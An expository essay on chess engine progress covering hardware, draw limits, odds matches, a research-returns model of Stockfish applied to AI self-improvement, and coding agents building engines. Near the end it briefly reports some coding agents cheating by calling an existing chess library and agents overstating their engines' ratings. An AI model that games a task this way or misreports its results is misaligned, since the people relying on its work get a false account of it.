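Opening books, endgame tables and learned knowledge take computing power to produce, so whether the strength they add counts as software depends on the purpose of the comparison. For someone who plays or analyses with Stockfish, it does, because the developers did the work once and every user can download the result and run it on the computer they already have. It counts partly as hardware if the aim is to find out what better ideas can achieve without better computers. Christiano therefore wanted to exclude these aids if producing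 them took more computing power than the makers of the old engine could have obtained, or at least to measure their influence separately.

In the discussion of his proposal, one commenter objected that this would leave little to measure, because the large gains in Go and chess engines came mainly from new hardware that made it practical to train neural networks, while the search algorithms were comparatively old. AlphaZero supports this argument, since its training used thousands of special chips. The matches with Stockfish versions from before NNUE are evidence that the argument doesn't hold in general. Software had already gained a factor of over 1,000 on Fruit without any network, compared with the factor of three to four that Kaufman estimated for Stockfish 12.

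But the engines of 2020 also depended on Fishtest. Testing Stefan Geschwentner's patch, described earlier, took about 4,500 core-hours. Stockfish 8 searched about 6,200 positions per second on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 and about 4.5 million on each core of Hippke's 2021 processor, some 700 times as many. Even if Fishtest's average core is only half as fast as one of Hippke's, the Pentium would have needed nearly two centuries to play the same games. Fishtest had no counterpart in the 1990s mostly because computers were too slow, and partly because nobody had thought of it.

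The hardware Hyatt used for testing also contributed to the 360 Elo that Crafty gained from software. He wrote in *Hardware vs Software* that two computer clusters let him judge a change to the engine within an hour, and that many ideas that had sounded good turned out to make it weaker.

Scoring Stockfish 19's training data, as Leela did, would have been even less feasible on the 1994 PC in Hippke's study. If each score took 7.6 billion operations, as it would with the Chessformer, the PC would have needed more than 300,000 years to score 100 billion positions, which are only part of the data. It might have been able to run a small network very slowly, but it could never have been used to train one this way.

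ChessDB, an online database, has kept hundreds of cores analysing positions with Stockfish, and held over 45 billion positions by the release of Stockfish 17. Users can look up openings in it, but Stockfish plays without it, so that computing power doesn't affect these comparisons.

Chris Whittington argued in *The future of computer chess* that NNUE and continuation histories exist only because computers now have plenty of memory, and guessed that hardware had made most software progress possible. Another contributor proposed a strict test, under which an algorithm's success may count as hardware progress if the algorithm doesn't fit into the 64 kilobytes of program memory and 8 kilobytes of working memory of an early-1990s chess computer.

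Small modern engines suggest that this goes too far. Zhukov pointed to ice4, a 4,096-byte engine with a CCRL rating of 3151. It earned that rating with a modern processor and modern working memory, so it wouldn't pass the strict test, but the ideas that make it strong take up very little space. A programmer replied to Whittington that he had barely fitted an NNUE engine into 320 kilobytes of working memory, far less than a PC had in 1997.

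Nobody has run a fair test of ideas alone, which would give a team today's knowledge but only the computers of 1997, for both development and play. Rybka 3 may be the closest evidence, because it predates both Fishtest and neural evaluation in chess, and on one slow core it was still competitive with strong rivals running on four fast cores. How much computing power Vasik Rajlich used to develop it is unknown.

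## Draws, perfect play and how much room is left

Most experts believe that perfect play from the normal starting position leads to a draw. If so, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who avoids mistakes that lose the game. This limits how large a rating lead can become, so top engines' ratings must level off as the engines approach perfect play. Ratings could also level off while engines still make many mistakes, if no rival is good enough to exploit them.

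### How draws limit a rating lead

Suppose two players draw a share d of their games and the stronger one wins all the others. The stronger player's average score is 1 − d/2, so by the Elo formula

largest possible lead = 400 × log10((2 − d) / d)

| Share of draws | Stronger player's score | Largest possible lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 89 |
| 89% | 55.5% | 38 |
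| 95% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 99% | 50.5% | 3.5 |

Stockfish is close to this limit in matches against its own older versions. Its developers played version 17 against version 14 in 35,840 game pairs from balanced openings, with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Version 17 lost only 131 pairs. About 79 per cent of the games were draws, assuming nearly all the tied pairs consisted of two draws. At that draw rate the largest possible lead is 73 Elo, and version 17 led by 72, so it could extend its lead only by winning games it now draws.

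The limit applies to two players who meet each other. A rating list can span a much wider range, because the best engine draws with its nearest rivals but beats weaker engines, which beat others. The room left for improvement depends on how often the best engine would draw against a perfect player, and matches between engines can't measure that. If two engines overlook the same winning move, their game may end in a draw where a perfect player would have won.

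### How often the best players draw

Draws become more common as players get stronger. Rebel 13 counted them in large collections of games.

| Players | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Humans rated 2700 or more | 52.5% |
| Engines rated 3200 or more, CCRL's slower list | 62.6% |
| Engines rated 3300 or more, same list | 74.9% |
| Engines rated 3400 or more, same list | 84.7% |
| TCEC finals, seasons 10 to 14 | 89.0% |

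The last two rows are based on only 203 and 402 games. Thinking time also affects the draw rate, since engines rated 3400 or more drew only 66.7 per cent of their games on CCRL's faster list.

More recent engines draw even more often when they are evenly matched. When Stockfish 14 had eight times as much thinking time as Stockfish 17, up to 96 per cent of their games from balanced openings ended in draws. Top correspondence players, who have days for each move and may consult engines, draw nearly all their games.

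Draws also become more common as a single engine gets stronger. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) had a deliberately weakened Stockfish play itself at three strength settings. It drew 1.1 per cent of its games at the lowest setting, 12.8 per cent at the middle one and 16.2 per cent at the highest. All this suggests that perfect play leads to a draw, but nobody has proved it.

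### What tablebases prove

Only endgame tablebases contain proven perfect play. The programs that build them start from checkmates and work backwards through every earlier position, so each result is proven rather than estimated. Tablebases also show which moves preserve a win or a draw.

The largest complete tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, which is roughly 4 × 10^14 positions. Shannon estimated that chess has about 10^43 positions in all, so the tablebases cover about one in 2 × 10^28. Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about a hundred, and a game starts with 32 pieces.

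Engines seem to play endings with six or fewer pieces well without tablebases. In fast games, six-piece tablebases added about 16 Elo to pre-NNUE versions of Stockfish, but less than 3 to Stockfish 15. Engines may have little room left to improve in these endings, though that doesn't show the same is true of positions with more pieces.

### Estimates of a perfect player's rating

In Hex, a board game that can't end in a draw, researchers can measure how far a program is from perfect play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) uses boards of up to 9 × 9 cells. An existing program plays perfectly on these boards, and the paper sets its rating to zero. Chess has no perfect program to compare engines with, so estimates of a perfect player's rating rely on extrapolation.

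Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, defended a rating limit of 3500 or 3600 in *Truth From Zero* (2017). He assumed that slightly randomised versions of the best engines of the day could score at least 10 to 15 per cent against any opponent. Those scores correspond to rating gaps of 382 and 301 points. TCEC then rated Stockfish at 3226, and adding the gaps to that rating gives about 3610 and 3530, close to his range.

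Results from later engines cast doubt on an assumption behind Regan's estimate. In five-second games from ordinary openings, Stockfish 15 was 428 points stronger than Stockfish 9, which came out weeks after his post. With that gap, the older version would score 8 per cent. Regan may still be right about slow games, in which Stockfish 9 would make fewer mistakes and draw more often.

Regan had reached a similar figure earlier by another route. Regan and Haworth, in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, judged human players by the quality of their moves and not by their results, using an engine's deep search as the reference. A straight line fitted to players rated between 2200 and 2700 gives

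rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error per move

A player who makes no errors would be rated 3571, an extrapolation almost 900 points beyond the strongest players in the data. An "error" here means a departure from the move Rybka 3 chose at a depth of 13 plies, and later engines easily beat Rybka 3. A perfect player would sometimes choose a better move than Rybka 3 did, and that move would count as an error.

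Others put the limit higher. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel claims that no player or program will get much beyond 4000, but the article has a chatbot guess at his reasons instead of stating them. A contributor to *Progress over the last 18 years*, a thread started by Banks, extended charts of draw rates against ratings and concluded that a player becomes unbeatable at around 4200. This assumes that the draw rate keeps rising at the same pace among engines much stronger than any yet built.

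Even a random player's chance of drawing limits how much stronger a perfect player can be. Suppose a drawn game lasts 40 moves and the random player has 35 legal moves each turn, at least one of which keeps the draw. Its chance of drawing is at least 1 in 35^40, so a perfect player can be at most about 24,800 Elo stronger. This bound holds under those assumptions but is far too loose to be useful.

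These figures differ partly because they are on different scales. In 2018 CCRL's two lists rated Stockfish 9 at 3381 and 3491, while TCEC had rated a slightly older version at 3226. A limit of 3600 on TCEC's scale could therefore be well above 3700 on CCRL's. By 2026 CCRL's ratings for Fischer random chess had passed 4000, but that reflects how that list's scale is set more than it bears on Friedel's claim.

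There is also no single perfect player. If six moves in a position all keep the draw, perfect play allows any of them. One perfect player might choose the simplest and let a grandmaster draw easily, while another might choose the move most likely to make the opponent err. The second would have a much higher rating. Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, makes the point that when two moves are equally good against perfect play, the better one is whichever scores more against the actual opponent.

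### Better moves without better results

Results from balanced openings are close to saturation, but testers can still separate the best engines by choosing harder openings. Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41 in the TCEC season 29 final, which ended in April 2026 (Blass, 2026, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*). That score corresponds to a lead of 63 Elo. Leela lost the six previous finals with scores between 41.5 and 48 points, so the winner's margin has not been shrinking steadily.

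The quality of engines' moves still has room to improve. The best evidence comes from matches in which an older engine gets enough extra time to equal a newer one. When Stockfish 17 had ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long to keep up. When Stockfish 17 had six times that allowance, the developers found that Stockfish 14 needed about 16 times as long as Stockfish 17. Although the older version needed far more extra time in the longer games, version 17's lead at equal times, from balanced openings, was smaller in those games, at 72 Elo compared with 108 in the short ones.

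Engines' scores on tests with fixed answers can stop rising while their play is still getting stronger. Rebel 13 gave several engines one second per position on 1,500 positions and awarded points for good moves. Between versions 5 and 7, Stockfish's CCRL rating rose by 111 points, but its test score fell slightly, from 12,883 to 12,831. Perhaps the positions no longer tested the aspects of Stockfish's play that were still improving, or some of the listed answers were not the best moves.

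Newer versions also keep finding mistakes in the play of older ones, such as the rook move that Stockfish 12 chose and Stockfish 14 rated as a blunder. Stockfish's developers were still improving its evaluation of fortresses in version 18 and its search for forced mates in August 2026. These examples show that engines still make errors, but not how many games those errors decide.

Usefulness to human players is harder to measure. Someone who only wants to know whether a move loses a piece gained little from the last few hundred Elo. Humans have also long been unable to compete with engines in ordinary games. Kaufman writes in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that even a Leela network trained for handicap games would win every normal game against any human, except perhaps for one draw in many thousands. A player preparing for a tournament does still benefit from faster analysis.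 Knowing which of several sound moves is hardest to answer would help more, but an engine that only estimates the result of best play doesn't provide that.

### Giving up a piece

Humans can compete with engines again in games at odds, where the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. A missing piece is a large handicap against good opponents. In a Rebel 13 test, Stockfish 11 started without a knight in 6,000 games against 30 engines. It scored 21.1 per cent, and its rating in that pool was 2713, compared with 3765 with all its pieces.

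Leela's developers first used their ordinary network with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine assume that its opponent is weaker. This version lost a match at knight odds to the grandmaster David Navara in March 2024. They then trained a specialised network on games in which Leela, without a knight, played an engine that imitated strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*).

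The following table lists Leela's main results against grandmasters. The times are the human's; Leela usually moved in a second or two.

| Date | Grandmaster | Leela's handicap | Time per side | Leela–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | 5 min + 3 s, then 3 min + 2 s | 3–7 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | 3 min + 2 s and slower | 9.5–4.5 |
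| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5–0.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 14–2 |
| After May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, so the contrast between their matches suggests that the specialised network helped a great deal. However, the matches lasted only 10 and 14 games, so luck could have had a large effect. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the improvement to the new network. Caruana was ranked second in the world when he lost. According to Kaufman, players in the world's top 50 had played 80 games at these odds before Nakamura's match, winning none and scoring 4 per cent.

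### Why Leela needs to expect mistakes

An engine that assumes perfect replies plays badly when it starts a knight down. It evaluates every move as losing, so it has little basis for choosing one that makes the game difficult for its opponent. Sadler, the grandmaster who wrote about AlphaZero's style, observes that in odds games the best moves matter much less than creating and maintaining tension. Leela often has to give up even more material to get winning chances.

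Training against an imitation of human play teaches the network which positions people misplay, but the search can counteract this training. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found that Leela at queen odds became weaker when its ordinary search visited too many positions, because it then found the opponent's best replies and chose moves as if the opponent would play them.

Suppose move A sets a trap. On a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, the natural reply leads to a position worth 0.60 to Leela, and the correct reply leads to one worth 0.05. Move B is safer and is worth 0.10 whatever the reply. A long ordinary search concentrates on the correct reply to A, so A's average value falls towards 0.05 and Leela plays B. Joshi's method stops adjusting the opponent's choices after a set number of visits. If 70 per cent of the visits had gone to the natural reply by then, the search keeps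 that proportion, so A is worth 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435 and Leela plays A.

Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against the same opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Leela's wins, ordinary search | Leela's wins, Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The new search gained about 150 Elo against humans online, but it would be a poor choice against Stockfish, which finds the correct reply. The Elo system is based on the assumption that one number can describe a player's strength against everyone, which isn't true here.

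### How much room the handicaps leave

Extra time helps the human much more than it helps Leela, according to *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. Liang scored 2 out of 10 with three minutes plus two seconds per move, but 2.5 out of 4 in the slower games. Benjamin, who had advised IBM for Deep Blue's 1997 match, won his first two games against Leela. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* attributes both wins to closed, symmetrical pawn structures, long a weakness of engines. Leela's team raised its search limit by half after the first day, and Leela won one of the last five games and drew the other four. In the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), Kaufman acknowledged that the improvement could be a coincidence.

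Larger handicaps keep fast games competitive. At rook odds, Leela scored about 75 per cent in 59 blitz games against players in the world's top 50, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The humans therefore scored about 25 per cent, far more than the 4 per cent they had managed at knight odds. In the 2026 challenge, Leela gave up its queen for the opponent's knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried and failed to get a winning score before Xiong did. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra second per move mattered.

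Engines also have room to improve at smaller handicaps in slow games. In Jerusalem, Leela started without a rook in 31 games against players with an average rating of 2166, who had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its developers estimate that, at this speed, it would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. Magnus Carlsen was rated 2833 at the time of the Benjamin match, so by that estimate he would be a clear favourite with an extra knight.

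## The cost of further gains and what it says about self-improvement

Engines can still improve, but each improvement takes more work to find. Stockfish's records can be used to estimate how much more, because Fishtest logs every test and the developers regularly measure the engine's strength. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho did this in *Estimating Idea Production*, and their estimate has since become part of a debate about whether AI systems that do AI research could make AI progress speed up by itself.

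### A research model of Stockfish

The model comes from economics, where Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain the growth of productivity. It relates two quantities. Software efficiency, A, measures how much less computing power Stockfish needs for a given level of play than it did at the start. Research input, I, is the number of tests that Fishtest completes per day. In a short time dt, efficiency grows by

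dA / A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ × dt

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when developers run more tests at once, and β determines how much harder it gets to find improvements as the engine gets better.

Erdil and colleagues calculate A by converting Elo gains with the formula given earlier. Stockfish 17's stated lead of 46 Elo over version 16 converts to e^(46/142.987), or 1.38, so version 16 would need 38 per cent more computing power to play as well as version 17. The researchers fitted the model to 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength since 2013.

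| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | What the estimate implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | Once efficiency has doubled, the same research yields 28% slower growth |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | Twice as many tests per day speed up progress by 31% |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 | 1% growth in tests sustains 0.825% growth in efficiency |

The low value of λ means that research on Stockfish is hard to speed up by doing more of it at once. Doubling the pace would take nearly six times as many tests per day. One likely reason is that developers who work at the same time often try similar ideas.

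If developers ran the same number of tests each day, each gain of 46 Elo would take about 17 per cent longer than the one before. The eleventh would take 4.6 times as long as the first. To keep gaining 46 Elo in the same time, developers would have to run about 48 per cent more tests per day at each step.

A much simpler method, dividing Stockfish's annual efficiency growth of 55 per cent by the 23 per cent annual growth in tests, gives a very different r of 2.4. This method works only if progress has already settled at a pace the research can sustain, and according to the fitted model it hadn't. In that model, tests growing by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only 19 per cent a year, or about 27 Elo. The data show about 79 Elo a year, presumably because many easier improvements were still available in Fishtest's early years.

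### How reliable the estimate is

Erdil and colleagues checked whether the number of tests affects progress. If it had no effect, data favouring an effect this strongly would turn up only about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004). The same check on productivity across the US economy gave p = 0.13, so the evidence for the model is stronger for Stockfish. They also fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the data and used it to predict the rest. It made the remaining data about 16 times as probable as a model that ignored the number of tests did, which they call only a slight advantage.

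Stockfish's efficiency jumped when it switched to NNUE in 2020, which complicates the analysis. Ordinary random variation can't produce such a jump, so the researchers used a model that allows occasional large ones. Even then, simulated histories of Stockfish rarely contained a jump as big as the real one. The researchers also made sure the 2020 jump fell within the first 80 per cent of the data, because otherwise the comparison would have depended mainly on how well each model accounted for that single event.

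The number of tests also leaves out much of the research behind that jump. Yu Nasu and other shogi programmers did most of the research behind NNUE, and none of it appears in Fishtest's records. The records also omit the computing power that Leela's volunteers used to produce the positions on which Stockfish's networks were trained. If this uncounted research grew faster than the number of tests, the true r is lower than 0.825.

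The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. More tests may lead to more progress, but developers may also submit more tests when progress looks promising, as it did after NNUE arrived. Economists usually deal with this problem by finding something that affects progress only by changing the research input. A company that lent Fishtest thousands of computers for reasons unrelated to chess would be an example. Erdil and colleagues found nothing suitable with enough data. They warn that this problem could overturn their finding that the number of tests matters, and could make the effect look too large or too small.

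Converting Elo to efficiency probably lowers r. The next table compares this conversion with matches in which the older version got enough extra time to play as well as the newer one.

| Versions | Period | Yearly growth by the formula | Yearly growth by time-odds matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 to 13 | 2013–2021 | 55% | 43% |
| Stockfish 14 to 17 | 2021–2024 | 29% | at least 56% |

Growth fell by almost half according to the formula but rose according to the matches. The formula exaggerates the slowdown because it treats every Elo point as the same gain in efficiency, although a point now takes a larger increase in computing power than it used to. The two sets of matches used different thinking times, so the rise may not be real. The data behind the estimate were also downloaded in July 2023, before Stockfish 17 was released. Still, an exaggerated slowdown makes β too high and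 r too low. If λ stayed the same, r would exceed 1 if β were below 0.392, which is less than one and a half standard errors below the estimate.

### When growth would accelerate by itself

The value 1 matters because of what would happen if the improved software did the research. Suppose that each automated researcher needs a certain amount of computing power. Software that is twice as efficient then lets the same computers run twice as many researchers, so research input rises in proportion to efficiency. Replacing I with c × A in the model gives

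growth rate = θ × A^(−β) × (c × A)^λ = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive, and growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. If they are equal, efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. Since r is λ divided by β, growth accelerates by itself only if r is greater than 1.

The following table applies this to a program whose efficiency initially grows by 55 per cent a year, as Stockfish's did. It keeps β at Stockfish's value and varies λ to get the other values of r.

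| Research input | r | Years until efficiency is 1,000 times as high |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.825 | 99 |
| Rises with efficiency | 0.825 | 17 |
| Rises with efficiency | 1 | 13 |
| Rises with efficiency | 1.2 | 9 |

With r at 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after 19 years, which only means that the model no longer applies by then. For the first thousandfold gain, whether research input really rises with efficiency matters much more than whether r is slightly above or below 1. With r at 0.825, growth slows by only about 6 per cent each time efficiency doubles.

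The estimate for Stockfish is 1.2 standard errors below 1, with a rough 95 per cent interval of 0.53 to 1.12, so it doesn't exclude accelerating growth. The threshold is also lower if better software pays for more computers. In an illustrative model in *Estimating Idea Production*, growth accelerates when r + α exceeds 1, where α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 per cent.

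*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this work the most detailed empirical study so far of the returns to software research. It concludes that the evidence is inconclusive but that accelerating growth is plausible enough to prepare for. That is reasonable, since some of the known errors in the figure make it too high and others make it too low.

### From chess to AI research

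An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues from preliminary evidence that software alone could drive one. A laboratory can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years to design and build. The paper urges governments to prepare for such an explosion.

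Chess supports one part of this argument. Engines passed the best humans by 2006 at the latest, and Stockfish's efficiency still grew by more than 50% each year in the decade after 2013. The human level was evidently not a barrier, and the ratings give no sign that improvement was harder at that level than just below it.

But chess engines don't improve themselves in the way the argument requires, because getting better at chess doesn't help an engine write code. A stronger engine does provide better training targets for the next network, but people have chosen the network designs and written nearly all the patches. Stockfish's record is therefore evidence of what additional research achieves, but not of whether better software would supply that research.

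Chess also has a goal that never changes and an exact way to measure progress towards it. People who would lose every game to Stockfish have kept improving it, because a long enough match shows whether a change helps even if nobody understands why. AI researchers have comparable measures for narrow tasks, such as the computing power needed to reach a given score on a test. Erdil and colleagues point out that efficiency has no single value for AI systems in general. A narrow benchmark may become much easier while a broader one stays almost as hard.

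Another objection is that chess may be an unusual field, since researchers study it because its record is long and steady. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses the Stockfish figure because the data were by far the best available. The next table shows the other fields in *Estimating Idea Production*. SAT solvers are programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true, linear programming is a method of finding the best allocation of limited resources, and reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error.

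| Field | Efficiency doubled about every | r by dividing growth rates | r by the fuller method | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 15 months | 2.4 | 0.83 | about 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

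Chess has the lowest r by the fuller method, but this doesn't show that AI research has higher returns than chess. For each of the other fields, the researchers had only one average rate of progress, so the fuller method could barely correct the simple ratio. For chess they had detailed data, and the correction reduced the ratio by a factor of almost three. A correction of the same size would put computer vision and reinforcement learning well below 1, but nobody knows whether detailed data would lead to one.

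*GATE* takes only λ from the Stockfish estimate. It rounds the value to 0.4, then multiplies it by 0.35 because extra money doesn't buy a proportional increase in researchers' work. The result, 0.14, implies that doubling the money spent on AI software research would speed up progress by only about 10 per cent. However, *GATE* describes 0.4 as the return to human labour, while the input in the Stockfish estimate was completed tests, which require a lot of computing power as well as a developer's idea.

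That difference matters for self-improvement. If AI systems wrote ten times as many patches, Fishtest would still complete the same number of tests per day, because the volunteers' computers would already be busy. Research input wouldn't rise in proportion to efficiency, and progress would take closer to the 99 years in the first row of the earlier table than the 17 in the second. The extra patches would help mainly by giving developers better ideas to choose from.

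*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this problem for AI research in terms of σ, which measures how easily researchers' work can replace computing power. If σ is greater than 1, an explosion through software alone looks at least possible. If σ is less than 1, a fixed stock of computers limits useful research, however many automated researchers there are. An explosion then requires each discovery to make the next one easier, meaning β is negative, and in that case even a constant number of human researchers could cause one. For Stockfish, β is more than seven standard errors above zero. If β were also positive in AI research and computing power were the bottleneck, a high r wouldn't be enough for an explosion.

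AI research may escape the bottleneck more easily than chess engine development does. A more efficient training method lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. Fishtest gets little of this benefit because it plays games at fixed time controls, so a more efficient engine plays better but doesn't get through more games.

Paul Christiano and a critic of his proposed experiment discussed the same question of how much research can achieve without better computers. The evidence from chess partly supports both sides. Newer engines are far more efficient on the same machine, but Stockfish's developers needed Fishtest's computers to find many of the improvements. Adding automated researchers while keeping today's computers would therefore probably speed up work on engines, but by much less than the increase in researchers.

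### Coding agents as engine developers

AI systems have begun to do some of the programming. Acher and Jézéquel (*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, 2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, write chess engines without giving them any chess knowledge. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and react to the results. The agents produced 34 engines in 17 programming languages, with at least one working engine in each. The languages included COBOL, the typesetting language LaTeX and Brainfuck, a deliberately impractical language with eight commands.

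The strongest engines, all in mainstream compiled languages such as C and Rust, reached 1900 to 2100 Elo. A typical engine in a mainstream language took a handful of prompts and cost an estimated $2 to $30. Engines in the more difficult languages cost $60 to $480 and were hundreds or thousands of Elo weaker. A few agents cheated by calling an existing chess library instead of programming the game themselves.

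The agents also tested their own engines without being told to, but they overestimated the engines' ratings by 200 to 1,100 Elo because they played too few games, at time controls too short for a proper search. They used these results to decide whether a change had helped and when to stop, so they often stopped too early. Stockfish's developers had made a similar mistake before Fishtest, when they unknowingly let the engine get weaker for months.

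An agent can achieve much more when a person organises the testing. *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026) presents an engine that Claude wrote in about a week under Hogarth's direction. The engine has null-move pruning, late move reductions, singular extensions, Lazy SMP and an NNUE network trained on its own games. Hogarth wrote that most of the technical choices came from Claude. He set the goals, ran the tests on his own PC and dropped a couple of changes that turned out to be no better.

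Hogarth estimated Sable's rating at about 3200 on CCRL's blitz scale. He based this on 100 to 180 games against each of four rated engines, which gave values between 3150 and 3260. No independent rating supports the estimate. A CCRL tester wrote in the forum thread *Rexigon chess* that CCRL's lists contained only one engine created by AI. A rating of 3200 would be less impressive than it sounds, because ice4 reached 3151 with a 4,096-byte program. Claude combined published ideas very quickly, but that doesn't show it could find new ones.

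Improving Stockfish is a harder test, since its developers have already tried most of the published ideas. In July 2025 Matovic argued in *ChatGPT usage in computer chess?* that a language model couldn't yet contribute, because nobody had built a system that let it form ideas about the engine, test them and learn from the results. Another programmer, Jost Triller, replied that he was working on one. His scripts had a language model propose patches and tested them on OpenBench, and he submitted the successful ones to Fishtest by hand. Of roughly 500 patches, three had passed Fishtest's short test. When Matovic wondered whether this was just trial and error, Triller agreed, but said that humans did the same with a better success rate.

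In August 2025 one of Triller's patches also passed the long test, after 321,012 games. It won 82,891, lost 81,995 and drew the rest, a gain of about 1 Elo with a margin of error of 0.6. Luck could have played a part, since a worthless patch passes both tests about once in 1,700 attempts. If Triller had sent 500 worthless patches straight to Fishtest, there would have been about a one in four chance of at least one passing both. His own tests beforehand made a lucky pass less likely. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that a language model can find a small improvement to one of the most heavily optimised programs.

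It is weaker evidence of how much such models contribute in practice. Stockfish gained strength faster in 2026, but the Stockfish team's announcement of version 19 highlights the new network design and better training, and doesn't mention code written by AI. Language models have improved a lot since Triller's experiment, so his success rate is probably out of date. However, the computing time needed to check a patch doesn't depend on who wrote it. At Fishtest's usual speed, the long test of Triller's patch took about 16,000 core-hours, or nearly two years on a single core, to confirm a gain of 1 Elo.
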